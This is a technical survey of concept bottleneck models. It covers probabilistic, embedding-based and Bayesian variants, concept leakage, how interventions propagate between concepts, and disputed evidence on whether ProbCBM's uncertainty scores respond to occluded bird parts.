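# Probabilistic, stochastic and energy-based concept bottleneck models

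## Concept bottleneck models and the assumption that concepts are independent

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts human-understandable properties of the input, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a CBM scores concepts like "yellow breast" or "black crown" and predicts the species from the scores. A person can see which concepts led to the classification, correct a wrong one, and see how the classification changes. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species from pixels through layers with no assigned meaning, so a person can't inspect or correct it in this way.

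The idea goes back at least to 2009, when researchers applied it to faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook those early versions in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived it with a simple method that works with any neural network. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training loss that ties each unit to its concept. The best CBM was only modestly less accurate at identifying bird species, with an error rate of 19.9% against 17.5% for the same network trained without concepts. On grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the CBM was slightly better than the network trained without concepts.

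This standard design gives each concept a single score and treats the concepts as independent given the image. Later models replace the scores with probability distributions, either to express the kind of uncertainty behind a score or to capture how concepts relate to each other.

### From photograph to concepts to species

Take a photograph of a Kentucky Warbler, a small songbird. Yellow breast and yellow belly are among its most typical concepts in the analysis by Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept predictor, usually a pretrained image network with a linear layer on top, maps the photograph $x$ to one real number per concept, the logit $\mu_i(x)$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$ turns each logit into a probability, so that a logit of 0.4 becomes about 0.6. Write $c_i = 1$ if concept $i$ is present and $c_i = 0$ if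 it is absent, and let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_C)$ be the whole vector of $C$ concepts. The standard CBM gives that vector the probability

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{C} p(c_i \mid x), \qquad p(c_i = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(\mu_i(x)).$$

The product expresses conditional independence, which means that once the photograph is known, learning one concept gives no further information about another. The scores for breast and belly can still rise and fall together across many photographs, because both come from the same image. The assumption concerns only the uncertainty that remains after the model has processed the image. Little remains when both probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the assumption matters more when the image leaves the concepts uncertain, for example when a branch hides half of the warbler.

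Suppose the model gives "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" a probability of 0.6 each. Under the product rule, the probability that both parts are yellow is 0.36, the probability that neither is yellow is 0.16, and the probability that exactly one is yellow is 0.48. The model therefore assigns nearly half the probability to an unusual kind of bird, since different parts of a bird usually share a color, as Xu and colleagues remark.

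The label predictor supplies the second step. It is often a single linear layer, and it gives a probability $p(y \mid c)$ for each label $y$ given a concept vector. Because the true vector is uncertain, the prediction averages over all of them, as Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, spells out:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^C} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Two concepts give four terms, and the 112 concepts in the usual bird dataset give about $5 \times 10^{33}$. Implementations therefore sample a limited number of concept vectors and average the label predictions for them.

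Koh and colleagues compared several ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor. Joint training fits both parts at once, with a weight that sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to label accuracy. On birds, joint training gave the 19.9% error above, while independent and sequential training both gave about 24%. Part of that advantage may arise because joint training lets the predicted concepts drift from their intended meanings.

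### Soft bottlenecks, hard bottlenecks and leakage

A soft bottleneck passes the concept probabilities or logits to the label predictor. For the half-hidden warbler, it passes 0.6 and 0.6. A hard bottleneck passes only zeros and ones, so the label predictor always receives a definite description, such as yellow breast and yellow belly, and the uncertainty enters through the averaging in the formula above. Hard bottlenecks often lose some accuracy because they discard the other information in the scores. In Park's runs the loss was small. Hard bottlenecks scored 67.3% against 67.5% for soft ones on bird species, and 38.0% against 39.3% on a harder task with a hundred classes.

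Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the label that is not part of the concepts' meaning. A bird's breast is either yellow or not, but a score can be 0.62 or 0.71, and the difference can encode something else that helps to identify the species. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in jointly trained models, where the training objective rewards it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it can also occur without joint training. They trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images of digits that included no fours or fives, and a second network could still use those two scores to tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They also found that hard concepts do not fully prevent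 leakage, since a moderately large set of zeros and ones can encode a good deal about an image. A leaking model gives misleading explanations. It may also respond badly to corrections, because replacing a score with the true value erases the extra information the label predictor relied on.

One widely used variant widens the concept layer on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a vector instead of a number. For every concept, the concept embedding model (CEM) computes a "present" embedding $e_i^{+}$ and an "absent" embedding $e_i^{-}$ from the image, estimates the concept's probability $p_i$ from the two, and passes on the mixture

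$$e_i = p_i\, e_i^{+} + (1 - p_i)\, e_i^{-}.$$

A user who knows that the breast is yellow sets $p_i$ to 1, which leaves only the "present" embedding. To prepare the label predictor for such changes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use RandInt, which replaces a random quarter of the predicted probabilities with the true values during training. CEM predicts labels well, and on a face recognition task it beat a network without concepts by about five percentage points. But both embeddings are functions of the image, so they can carry much more information than the concept. Among birds with the same value for "white wings", for example, the embeddings clustered by species. CEM therefore meets the definition of a bottleneck only loosely. It also computes each $p_i$ separately, and so keeps the independence assumption. Most comparisons include CEM as a baseline, but they don't all train it the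 same way. Xu and colleagues used RandInt, whereas Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, left it out so that no model in their comparison was trained with corrected concepts.

### What a correction changes

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time. It changes a number inside the model and does not represent cause and effect among real birds. With a hard bottleneck, the user sets the concept to 0 or 1 and the model recomputes the label. A logit has no natural "true" value, so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its values on the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. In the x-ray task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a severity grade.

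Now let the user confirm that the half-hidden warbler has a yellow breast. The probability of "yellow breast" goes from 0.6 to 1, and the species prediction shifts accordingly. For the belly, the product rule gives

$$p(\text{belly} \mid x, \text{breast}) = \frac{0.36}{0.60} = 0.60,$$

exactly what it was before. A person told that the breast is yellow would have raised the estimate for the belly at once.

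Another model could assign 0.55 to "both yellow", 0.35 to "neither", and 0.05 to each of the mixed cases. The separate probabilities for breast and belly are still 0.6, so the user would see the same two scores as before. But after the user corrects the breast to yellow, the probability of a yellow belly rises to $0.55 / 0.60$, or about 0.92. The two models differ only in their joint distributions, so scores for single concepts cannot distinguish them. Propagation is the change that an intervention on one concept causes in the predictions of the others, and it is zero in the standard CBM.

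Xu and colleagues report that a standard CBM predicted 96.4% of individual bird concepts correctly, but got all 112 right for only 36.4% of the photographs. That is about four wrong concepts per photograph on average. If the mistakes were independent, fewer than 2% of photographs would have none. Instead, they are concentrated in the other 63.6% of photographs, which have about six each. When mistakes occur together like this, correcting one ought to help correct the rest. Some of the clustering may only mean that certain photographs are harder than others, so these figures suggest that there is something to gain but don't show how much.

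### Two complaints about the standard model

One of the two complaints behind the newer models is that correcting one concept does not update related ones. Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the example of a yellow warbler. If a user states that the bird's primary color is yellow, the model should also consider a yellow crown more likely. Otherwise, the user has to find and fix each related mistake by hand, which is tedious with a hundred concepts and hardly feasible with several hundred.

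The other complaint is that a single score doesn't show why the model is unsure. A probability of 0.5 for "yellow belly" may mean that a branch covers the belly. This uncertainty, called ambiguity, comes from the input, so more training data would not remove it. The score may also mean that the model has seen few birds of this kind. This is model uncertainty, which more data could reduce. A user would want to look for another photograph in the first case and distrust the model in the second. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) object in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* that a CBM predicts concepts deterministically even when the image leaves their presence ambiguous, and that this makes its explanations unreliable.

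A model can fix one of these defects without fixing the other. Kim and colleagues represent each concept by a distribution, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that this distribution has no terms linking the concepts, so they expect the model to respond to interventions much as CEM does. Some recent work addresses both defects. *ReCBM* (2026), for example, uses the uncertainty of each concept to decide which concepts may pass evidence to others and which should receive a correction from them.

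### The test data

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets.

| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Concepts | Source of concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 bird photographs | 200 | 112 | Crowdworkers, then a majority vote per species |
| AwA2 | 37,322 animal images | 50 | 85 | Attributes supplied with the dataset |
| CelebA | about 200,000 face images | 256 | 6 or 8 | Attributes annotated for each image |
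| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small images | 10 | 143 | CLIP |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 small images | 100 | 892 | CLIP |
| Synthetic | 50,000 vectors of 1,500 numbers | 2 | 100 | Generated with the data |

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) is the common benchmark, and the way its labels were made affects nearly every result. The original annotations cover 312 attributes, each marked by a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. They are noisy because workers may describe the same feature differently, such as calling a belly red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that occur in at least ten species.

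As a result, all photographs of a species share one concept vector. A warbler whose belly is hidden is still labelled "yellow belly", so the labels do not record ambiguity. They also omit differences between males and females and between young and adult birds. At most 200 different concept vectors occur, out of $2^{112}$ possible ones. The concepts on CUB are therefore strongly dependent, and a model can capture much of this dependence by narrowing down the species. Gains from propagation may well be larger on CUB than on data where individuals of a class differ. Koh and colleagues call their intervention results on CUB optimistic, since they assume that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species never vary.

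Studies also differ in what counts as one intervention. Koh and colleagues let the user state the wing color once, which sets every wing-color concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues correct one binary concept at a time, as does Park, so five interventions in their experiments provide less information from the user than five in Koh and colleagues'.

AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, appear less often. The CelebA task is not fully standardized. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use 6 attributes as concepts, while Xu and colleagues use 8.

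For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny everyday images, the language model GPT-3 generated the concepts. The labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, rather than from human annotators. Vandenhirtz and colleagues marked a concept as present if CLIP matched the image better to the concept's name than to its negation. The "true value" that a simulated user enters is therefore CLIP's output, and Park cautions that CLIP may not reflect what an individual image shows.

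Vandenhirtz and colleagues also provide synthetic data whose dependence structure is known exactly. The procedure draws 100 logits from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed random covariance matrix and sets each concept to 1 if its logit is at least zero. A random neural network with added noise generates the input from the logits, and a random linear function of the concepts determines which of the two labels applies. This setup favors any model that assumes Gaussian logits. However, the known matrix describes how the concepts vary together before the input is observed, and a model still has to learn the dependence that remains afterwards, which is what a correction can exploit.

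## Ambiguous inputs and concepts represented as Gaussian embeddings

Kim and colleagues proposed the probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM) to address the problem they had raised with ambiguous images. It replaces each concept's score with a Gaussian distribution and uses the width of that distribution as a measure of the concept's uncertainty. A concept can be uncertain for different reasons, so the width's usefulness depends on which of them it reflects.

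### A hidden leg and an unfamiliar leg

Suppose a CBM has to predict whether a bird has buff (pale yellowish brown) legs. If a branch covers the legs, the input is ambiguous because the photograph doesn't show their color, though the rest of the bird may hint at it. In another photograph the legs are in full view, but they are bright blue, a color that no bird in the training set had. A person would see at once that these legs are not buff, but the model might give almost any probability, because nothing in training constrained its output for blue legs. This is model uncertainty, and training on a few hundred photographs of blue-legged birds would remove most of it.

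Training several models on the same photographs shows the difference. The training set contains many hidden legs, so the models should all give similar, middling probabilities for the covered leg. It contains no blue legs, so for a blue leg one model may give a probability of 0.05 and another 0.9. The method in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) relies on this contrast. It measures model uncertainty by the variance among several prediction heads and trains a separate output for ambiguity.

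A single probability can express ambiguity about a yes-or-no concept. If a branch hides a bird's legs, and half of the birds that look the same above the branch have buff legs, then a prediction of 0.5 for "buff legs" is correct and expresses all of the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues call the CBM's concept prediction deterministic, but that prediction is a probability and can be 0.5.

Their complaint is stronger when applied to training. CUB's labels ignore whether a part is visible, and random cropping, a common way to vary training images, cuts off more parts. A CBM trained this way learns to give high probabilities to parts that aren't visible. Those probabilities may even match the labels, because if the head and wings identify the species, they also determine the leg label. But a user who reads "buff legs: 0.98" will take it as a description of the legs in the image, and may not guess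 that the model inferred it from the head.

### What a spread adds to a probability

Let the logit $\eta$ of a concept be random, with a Gaussian distribution of mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The concept's probability is then the average of the sigmoid over that distribution:

$$p(c = 1 \mid x) = \int \sigma(\eta)\, \mathcal{N}(\eta;\, m, s^2)\, d\eta \;\approx\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

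The integral has no closed form. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives the approximation on the right by matching the sigmoid near zero to the cumulative normal curve, which makes the integral easy to solve.

Two models can give a concept nearly the same probability even if one has a moderate, fixed logit and the other has a logit with a higher mean and a large variance. For example, a logit fixed at 2 gives $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.881. For a logit distributed as $\mathcal{N}(4,\, 7.6)$, the square root in the approximation is very nearly 2, so the approximation also gives about $\sigma(2)$. Numerical integration gives 0.889, and a variance of about 8.4 would make the two probabilities equal.

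With a hard bottleneck, the two models also behave in the same way. The label predictor receives a 1 in about 88% of the draws and a 0 in the rest, whichever model produced them. If the logits of different concepts are independent, the same holds for the whole concept vector:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{C} \int p(c_i \mid \eta_i)\, \mathcal{N}(\eta_i;\, m_i, s_i^2)\, d\eta_i .$$

This is the product rule of the standard CBM with slightly different logits. The spread doesn't change any prediction, including the species prediction before or after any correction.

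Many pairs of mean and variance give the same probability and therefore the same training loss, so the concept labels do not determine which pair the model learns. The variance that such a model reports depends on the parameters' starting values or an extra term in the loss, and not on the data alone.

A spread can affect predictions if the concepts are not independent or the bottleneck is not hard. Correlated logits change the joint distribution of the concepts, even with a hard bottleneck. With a soft bottleneck, the spread directly affects the label predictor's inputs. For $\mathcal{N}(4,\, 7.6)$, draws one standard deviation below and above the mean give probabilities of 0.78 and 0.999. Averaging the label predictions over such draws generally gives a different result from predicting the label with a fixed probability of 0.88. Even where predictions stay the same, the model can show the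 user the spread alongside the probability. ProbCBM has a soft bottleneck and shows the spread, but it keeps the concepts independent.

### How ProbCBM works

The representation comes from image retrieval. In 2019 Oh and colleagues mapped each image to a distribution over an embedding space instead of a single point, and Chun and colleagues later extended the method to matching images with captions. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes the width of such an embedding as a sign that the image itself is blurred, occluded or open to several interpretations. ProbCBM is therefore designed to handle the example of the covered leg, but not that of the blue leg.

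A shared image network first turns the photograph into a map of features. From this map, a small separate module for each concept computes a mean vector $m_i(x)$ and a vector of variances $v_i(x)$, each with 16 entries. Together they define a Gaussian embedding of the concept:

$$z_i \mid x \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(m_i(x),\, \mathrm{diag}(v_i(x))\big).$$

The covariance matrix is diagonal, which means that it has the variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

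To turn an embedding into a probability, ProbCBM compares it with two anchors, a "present" point $z_i^{+}$ and an "absent" point $z_i^{-}$. The model learns both during training, and they are the same for every photograph. For a sample $z_i$ from the Gaussian, the probability depends on which anchor is closer:

$$p(c_i = 1 \mid z_i) = \sigma\big(a\,(\lVert z_i - z_i^{-}\rVert - \lVert z_i - z_i^{+}\rVert)\big),$$

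where $a$ is a learned positive scale that starts at 5. With that value, a sample at distance 1.0 from "present" and 1.4 from "absent" gets $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. A sample equally far from both gets 0.5. ProbCBM draws 50 samples and averages their probabilities, a procedure known as Monte Carlo estimation.

Kim and colleagues explain that one anchor would not be enough. With only a "present" anchor, training would pull images with the concept toward it and push all others away, with no particular target. Images without the concept would then have much larger variances, so variance would partly indicate the concept's absence instead of uncertainty.

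The loss for the concept predictor has two terms. One is the usual cross-entropy between the averaged probability and the concept label. The other is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the embedding is from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=1}^{16}\left(m_{i,d}^2 + v_{i,d} - 1 - \ln v_{i,d}\right).$$

Without this term, the variances could shrink to zero, because clear images are easiest to classify when their embeddings are single points. The logarithm prevents this because $-\ln v$ grows without limit as the variance $v$ approaches zero. With a mean of 0, a dimension with variance 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a dimension with variance 0.01 adds 1.8. The term has a very small weight, $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

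The balance between the two terms should make the width depend on the image. If a leg is clearly buff, a wide embedding would put some samples nearer to "absent" and raise the cross-entropy, so training narrows it. If the label is hard to predict from the image, narrowing the embedding does little to lower the cross-entropy, and the KL term keeps the variances closer to 1. The width is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other images or concepts.

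The label predictor concatenates one sample per concept into a vector, with $112 \times 16 = 1{,}792$ entries on CUB, and a linear layer maps it to a point in a 128-dimensional space. Each species has a learned anchor in this space, and its probability is higher when the point is closer to its anchor. ProbCBM again averages over 50 samples.

Kim and colleagues first train the concept predictor for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), then the label predictor for 20. While training the label predictor, they replace each sampled embedding, with probability one half, by the anchor for the concept's true value. This resembles the RandInt procedure for CEM. Varying the proportion replaced changed accuracy noticeably only when they replaced every embedding.

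A user corrects a concept in ProbCBM by swapping its embedding for the correct anchor. The corrected embedding is a fixed point that conveys only the concept's value, whereas in CEM it remains a function of the photograph. Each uncorrected concept supplies 16 numbers, so leakage is still possible, and Kim and colleagues list it among the problems they did not solve.

### From concept uncertainty to label uncertainty

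ProbCBM measures the uncertainty of a concept by the geometric mean of its variances:

$$u_i = \Big(\prod_{d=1}^{16} v_{i,d}\Big)^{1/16}.$$

The product inside the brackets is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume the distribution occupies. Doubling a single variance raises $u_i$ by only about 4%, while doubling all of them doubles it. Computing $u_i$ requires no sampling because the network outputs the variances directly.

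The layer that combines the concepts is linear, so the combined point also has a Gaussian distribution. Its covariance is $W^{\top}\Sigma W$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of all 1,792 variances. The determinant of this covariance serves as the label uncertainty. Uncertainty about the legs therefore affects the label uncertainty only to the extent that the layer gives weight to the legs. This lets a user trace an uncertain species prediction back to uncertain concepts.

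Neither score uses the means, so a narrow embedding halfway between the anchors gets a low uncertainty even though its probability is 0.5. A wide embedding far on the "present" side gets a high uncertainty even though its probability is near 1. Similarly, if the combined point lies midway between two species anchors, the model gives the two species about equal probability even when the label uncertainty is small. A user who looks only at the width would miss these ambiguous cases.

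### Accuracy with and without the Gaussians

Kim and colleagues compared ProbCBM with a CBM and with a version of ProbCBM that uses points instead of Gaussians. On AwA2 they kept only the 45 attributes that a photograph can show, which excludes "fast" and "slow". The figures are averages over three runs.

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 224-pixel images | CBM | 95.0% | 67.0% |
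| | ProbCBM with points | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| | ProbCBM | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| CUB, 299-pixel images | CBM | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| | CEM | 95.4% | 75.9% |
| | ProbCBM | 95.6% | 71.8% |
| AwA2 | CBM | 97.5% | 87.7% |
| | ProbCBM with points | 97.5% | 88.0% |
| | ProbCBM | 97.5% | 88.0% |

On the smaller CUB images, ProbCBM gains one percentage point over the CBM, but point embeddings alone give 0.7 of that. The Gaussians add at most 0.3 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,794 test photographs, which is less than the variation between single runs. They make no difference on AwA2. Using the mean of each Gaussian at test time, instead of 50 samples, gave 67.9% accuracy on CUB. A soft bottleneck allows the spread of the Gaussians to alter predictions, but in practice it has little effect, so the case for ProbCBM has to rest on its uncertainty scores.

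### Does the width respond to hidden parts?

Kim and colleagues first tested ProbCBM on artificial images where they controlled what was visible. Each image contained up to four handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits. ProbCBM predicted 99.8% of the concepts correctly. When they covered the upper half of a digit, the model's uncertainty about that digit's concept rose sharply, and its uncertainty about the label also rose.

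Another example is harder to interpret. The digits 0 and 1 never occurred together, so a visible 0 implied that there was no 1, and the uncertainty for "1" was low. In an image with neither digit, the uncertainty for "1" was high. Yet a person can see that such an image contains no 1, and with 99.8% accuracy the model must usually get these cases right too. High uncertainty may therefore indicate missing evidence rather than a high chance of error.

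For the concept "buff leg", the embedding of a bird photograph with visible buff legs was near the "present" anchor, and that of one with red legs was near "absent". Two photographs in which the legs were not visible had wider embeddings that lay between the anchors. In AwA2, a picture of a deer without spots or horns had high uncertainty for both concepts, because the labels assign spots and horns to every deer.

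Kim and colleagues compared ProbCBM with a CBM, CEM, and a CBM with Monte Carlo dropout. They covered a square of 64 by 64 pixels at the center of each CUB photograph, a little under 5% of its area, and counted how often each model's uncertainty increased. Monte Carlo dropout estimates model uncertainty by running the network repeatedly at test time, here 50 times, with a random part switched off each time. ProbCBM's uncertainty increased for the largest share of photographs, for both concepts and labels. Adding dropout raised the CBM's share. On AwA2, ProbCBM's uncertainty also increased across a wide range of images.

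However, the test scored ProbCBM by the width of its embeddings and the other models by the entropy of their predicted probabilities, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. ProbCBM also predicts probabilities, and their entropy would have shown whether its advantage comes from the model or from the choice of score. The test also counts any increase in the score, however small.

Larger covered squares and stronger hue shifts produced larger increases. The hue result is relevant to the blue legs because a strong shift creates colors that few or no training photographs contain. The increase may therefore come from model uncertainty as much as from ambiguity, and a user who sees a wide embedding can't tell which caused it.

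Kim and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict mistakes. They sorted the CUB test photographs by uncertainty into ten equal groups, and accuracy was lower in the more uncertain groups for both concepts and labels. The width is therefore informative, but this result doesn't show that it is more informative than the probability, since predictions near 0.5 are also wrong more often than those near 0 or 1.

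In the last experiment, a simulated user corrected 28 groups of concepts, such as wing pattern or leg color, one group at a time. Label accuracy improved faster when the user started with the most uncertain group than when the order was random, and it reached 100% once every group was correct. That final accuracy is largely due to CUB's species-level labels, since the full concept vector nearly identifies the species. Label uncertainty also fell with each correction, which was almost inevitable because an anchor has no variance.

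### Contrary findings

Later papers often repeat these results without qualification. For instance, *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that ProbCBM's uncertainty increases when relevant visual information is obscured, is associated with lower accuracy, and makes interventions more effective. Others who have since tested the model reached less favorable conclusions.

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, used ProbCBM as a baseline for a standard CBM trained with a new loss. The loss samples concept values from the model and updates the model only where a sample disagrees with the label, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels than cross-entropy. They measured the standard CBM's uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, rescaled so that $p = 0.5$ gives 1. For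 ProbCBM they used the variances of the embedding, also rescaled to between 0 and 1.

On randomly chosen test photographs, ProbCBM often reported low uncertainty for concepts that were visually unclear. For a bird labeled "multi-colored tail", a standard CBM gave the concept a probability of 0.50, while ProbCBM gave it a probability of 0.00 with an uncertainty of 0.00, so it was wrong without any warning. For "white underparts", ProbCBM gave a probability of 1.00 but an uncertainty of 0.68, which rose to 0.76 in a zoomed-in view of the bird. The uncertainty of the CBM with the new loss fell from 0.82 to 0.53 after the zoom and reached the maximum of 1.00 when a block covered the bird.

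Such examples are weak evidence by themselves, as Penaloza and colleagues acknowledge. The selection also favors disagreement, because for each photograph they showed the concept with the highest uncertainty under each model. The concept with the highest uncertainty under a CBM will often have lower uncertainty under ProbCBM.

Their quantitative test is more serious. They placed blocks of three sizes at random positions over the CUB training photographs and recorded how the uncertainty changed for correct concepts. A good uncertainty score should mostly go up. Uncertainty rose fairly consistently for both the CBM with the new loss and the CBM with ordinary cross-entropy, with only a modest difference between them. ProbCBM's scores hardly changed, and the changes looked random whether or not the bird was visible. In this test, ProbCBM did worse than the plain CBM it was supposed to improve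 on.

The opposite outcomes may stem from how each team trained the model. Kim and colleagues trained the concept predictor first and did not update it with the label loss. Penaloza and colleagues trained both parts of ProbCBM jointly, to match the other models in their comparison. In joint training, the label loss also shapes the variances, and it may reduce them wherever a less variable input to the label predictor helps identify the species, even if the concept is hidden. Joint training raised ProbCBM's label accuracy from 74.2% to 76.6% on CUB but lowered it from 89.1% to 86.0% on AwA2. Penaloza and colleagues also took ProbCBM's extra settings from the original work without tuning them.

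The tests differ in other ways too. One covered the center of the image and counted photographs, while the other covered random positions and looked at changes for correctly predicted concepts. Each team found its own method to be the best. The results are compatible if ProbCBM's width responds to hidden parts under the original training procedure but not under joint training. That would still be a weakness, because many users of CBMs prefer joint training.

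Penaloza and colleagues also contradict Kim and colleagues, who had suggested that modeling uncertainty makes a CBM less dependent on correct concept labels. When Penaloza and colleagues randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, ProbCBM was extremely sensitive to the errors, and its performance dropped by about half on some measures.

### What hiding a body part can reveal

Both occlusion tests assume that a model should become less certain when part of a bird is hidden, which is doubtful with species-level labels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) measured how much a concept's predicted probability changes when they black out the body part it refers to or an unrelated part. If a model predicts tail color from the tail, only covering the tail should change the prediction.

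On CUB, ProbCBM's probabilities changed by 0.008 on average when the relevant part was missing and by 0.007 when an irrelevant part was missing. The standard CBM reacted more strongly, with changes of 0.113 and 0.107, but was no more selective. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer the color of a tail from the body or head. They also prove that whenever a concept is strongly correlated with enough others, a predictor can be accurate without using the relevant part of the image.

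The pattern was different on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. Covering the relevant object changed ProbCBM's probabilities by 0.024, while covering another object changed them by 0.008. Both changes are small, but the relevant object had the larger effect, as it should. A bowl's presence is harder to predict from the rest of the scene than a tail's color is from the rest of the bird.

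Raman and colleagues examined probabilities, not the widths of the embeddings, so their results don't settle the dispute over the uncertainty scores, but they show why CUB is poorly suited to settling it. If the visible parts of a bird identify its species, they also determine the label of a hidden tail, so the model's certainty is justified by its training data. But that certainty misleads a user who wants to know whether the tail was visible. CUB's annotators rated their confidence in each attribute from 1 to 4, and comparing the widths with those ratings would be a more direct test than covering parts of the image.

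### Why a correction does not spread

ProbCBM can suggest which concept to check first, but the answer has no effect on the other concepts. The reason lies in how Gaussian distributions respond to new information. Let $\Sigma_{ji}$ be the covariance between the embeddings of concepts $j$ and $i$. If a correction moves concept $i$ from its mean $m_i$ to the value $z_i'$, the standard formula, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues use for logits, gives concept $j$ a new mean and a new covariance:

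$$\bar{m}_j = m_j + \Sigma_{ji}\,\Sigma_{ii}^{-1}(z_i' - m_i), \qquad \bar{\Sigma}_{jj} = \Sigma_{jj} - \Sigma_{ji}\,\Sigma_{ii}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{ij}.$$

Suppose for simplicity that the embeddings for the half-hidden warbler's breast and belly are one-dimensional, each with variance 4, and that their covariance is 3. If the user's correction raises the value for the breast by 2, the mean for the belly goes up by $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 2 = 1.5$ and its variance drops from 4 to 1.75. ProbCBM sets all covariances to 0, so the same correction would leave the belly's mean and variance unchanged.

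The zero covariances between different concepts matter here. ProbCBM also has zero covariances between the 16 dimensions of a single concept, but making those nonzero would only change the shape of that concept's distribution. The shared image network can't carry a correction from one concept to another either, because it has already processed the photograph when the correction arrives.

A test in *ReCBM* supports this. It replaced a growing share of the predicted concepts with an uninformative 0.5 and measured the percentage of concepts the models still got right, averaged over three datasets and all shares from none to all. A model that links its concepts can restore some of the missing values from the remaining ones. ProbCBM reached 64.7% and an independently trained standard CBM 64.5%, while the ReCBM model, which passes evidence between related concepts, reached 86.6%. When the test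 flipped predictions to the opposite value instead of setting them to 0.5, ProbCBM and the standard CBM both scored 50.1%, against 76.0% for ReCBM.

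## Uncertainty about the model: Bayesian, credal and conformal methods

A user can't tell from the width of a ProbCBM embedding whether a bird's legs are hidden or unlike any in the training data. Bayesian methods address the second case by collecting many concept predictors that fit the training data about equally well and measuring how much their predictions for a new photograph disagree. Credal methods report the range of these predictions instead of their average. Conformal methods use held-out data to set a threshold and don't need a posterior.

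### From a posterior to two kinds of uncertainty

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the concept predictor and $D$ the training data. Bayes' rule combines a prior $p(\theta)$ with the data into a posterior, $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, which favors parameters that explain the concept labels well. The probability of a concept is the average prediction over this posterior:

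$$p(c_i = 1 \mid x, D) = \int \sigma(\mu_i(x; \theta))\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m .$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice $M$ parameter settings stand in for samples from the posterior, and $p_m$ is the prediction from the $m$-th setting. The settings often come from an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. More training data narrows the posterior, so the predictions agree more closely.

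Entropy measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no concept in bits: $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. With $\bar p$ as the average prediction, the total splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{model uncertainty}} .$$

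Suppose three ensemble members all give "buff legs" a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the model uncertainty is zero. We would expect this pattern when the legs are covered. Now suppose the members give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but the individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47, with a mean of 0.65. The remaining 0.35 bits are model uncertainty. A user who sees only the averaged score can't tell the two cases apart.

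Disagreement among the members also links the concepts, even if each member treats them as independent. Suppose the three members give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for both a yellow breast and a yellow belly. If a user confirms the yellow breast, Bayes' rule reweights the members in proportion to the probability each gave it. The probability of a yellow belly then rises from 0.5 to $(0.01 + 0.25 + 0.81)/1.5$, or about 0.71. If all three members had given 0.5 for both concepts, the probability would have stayed at 0.5.

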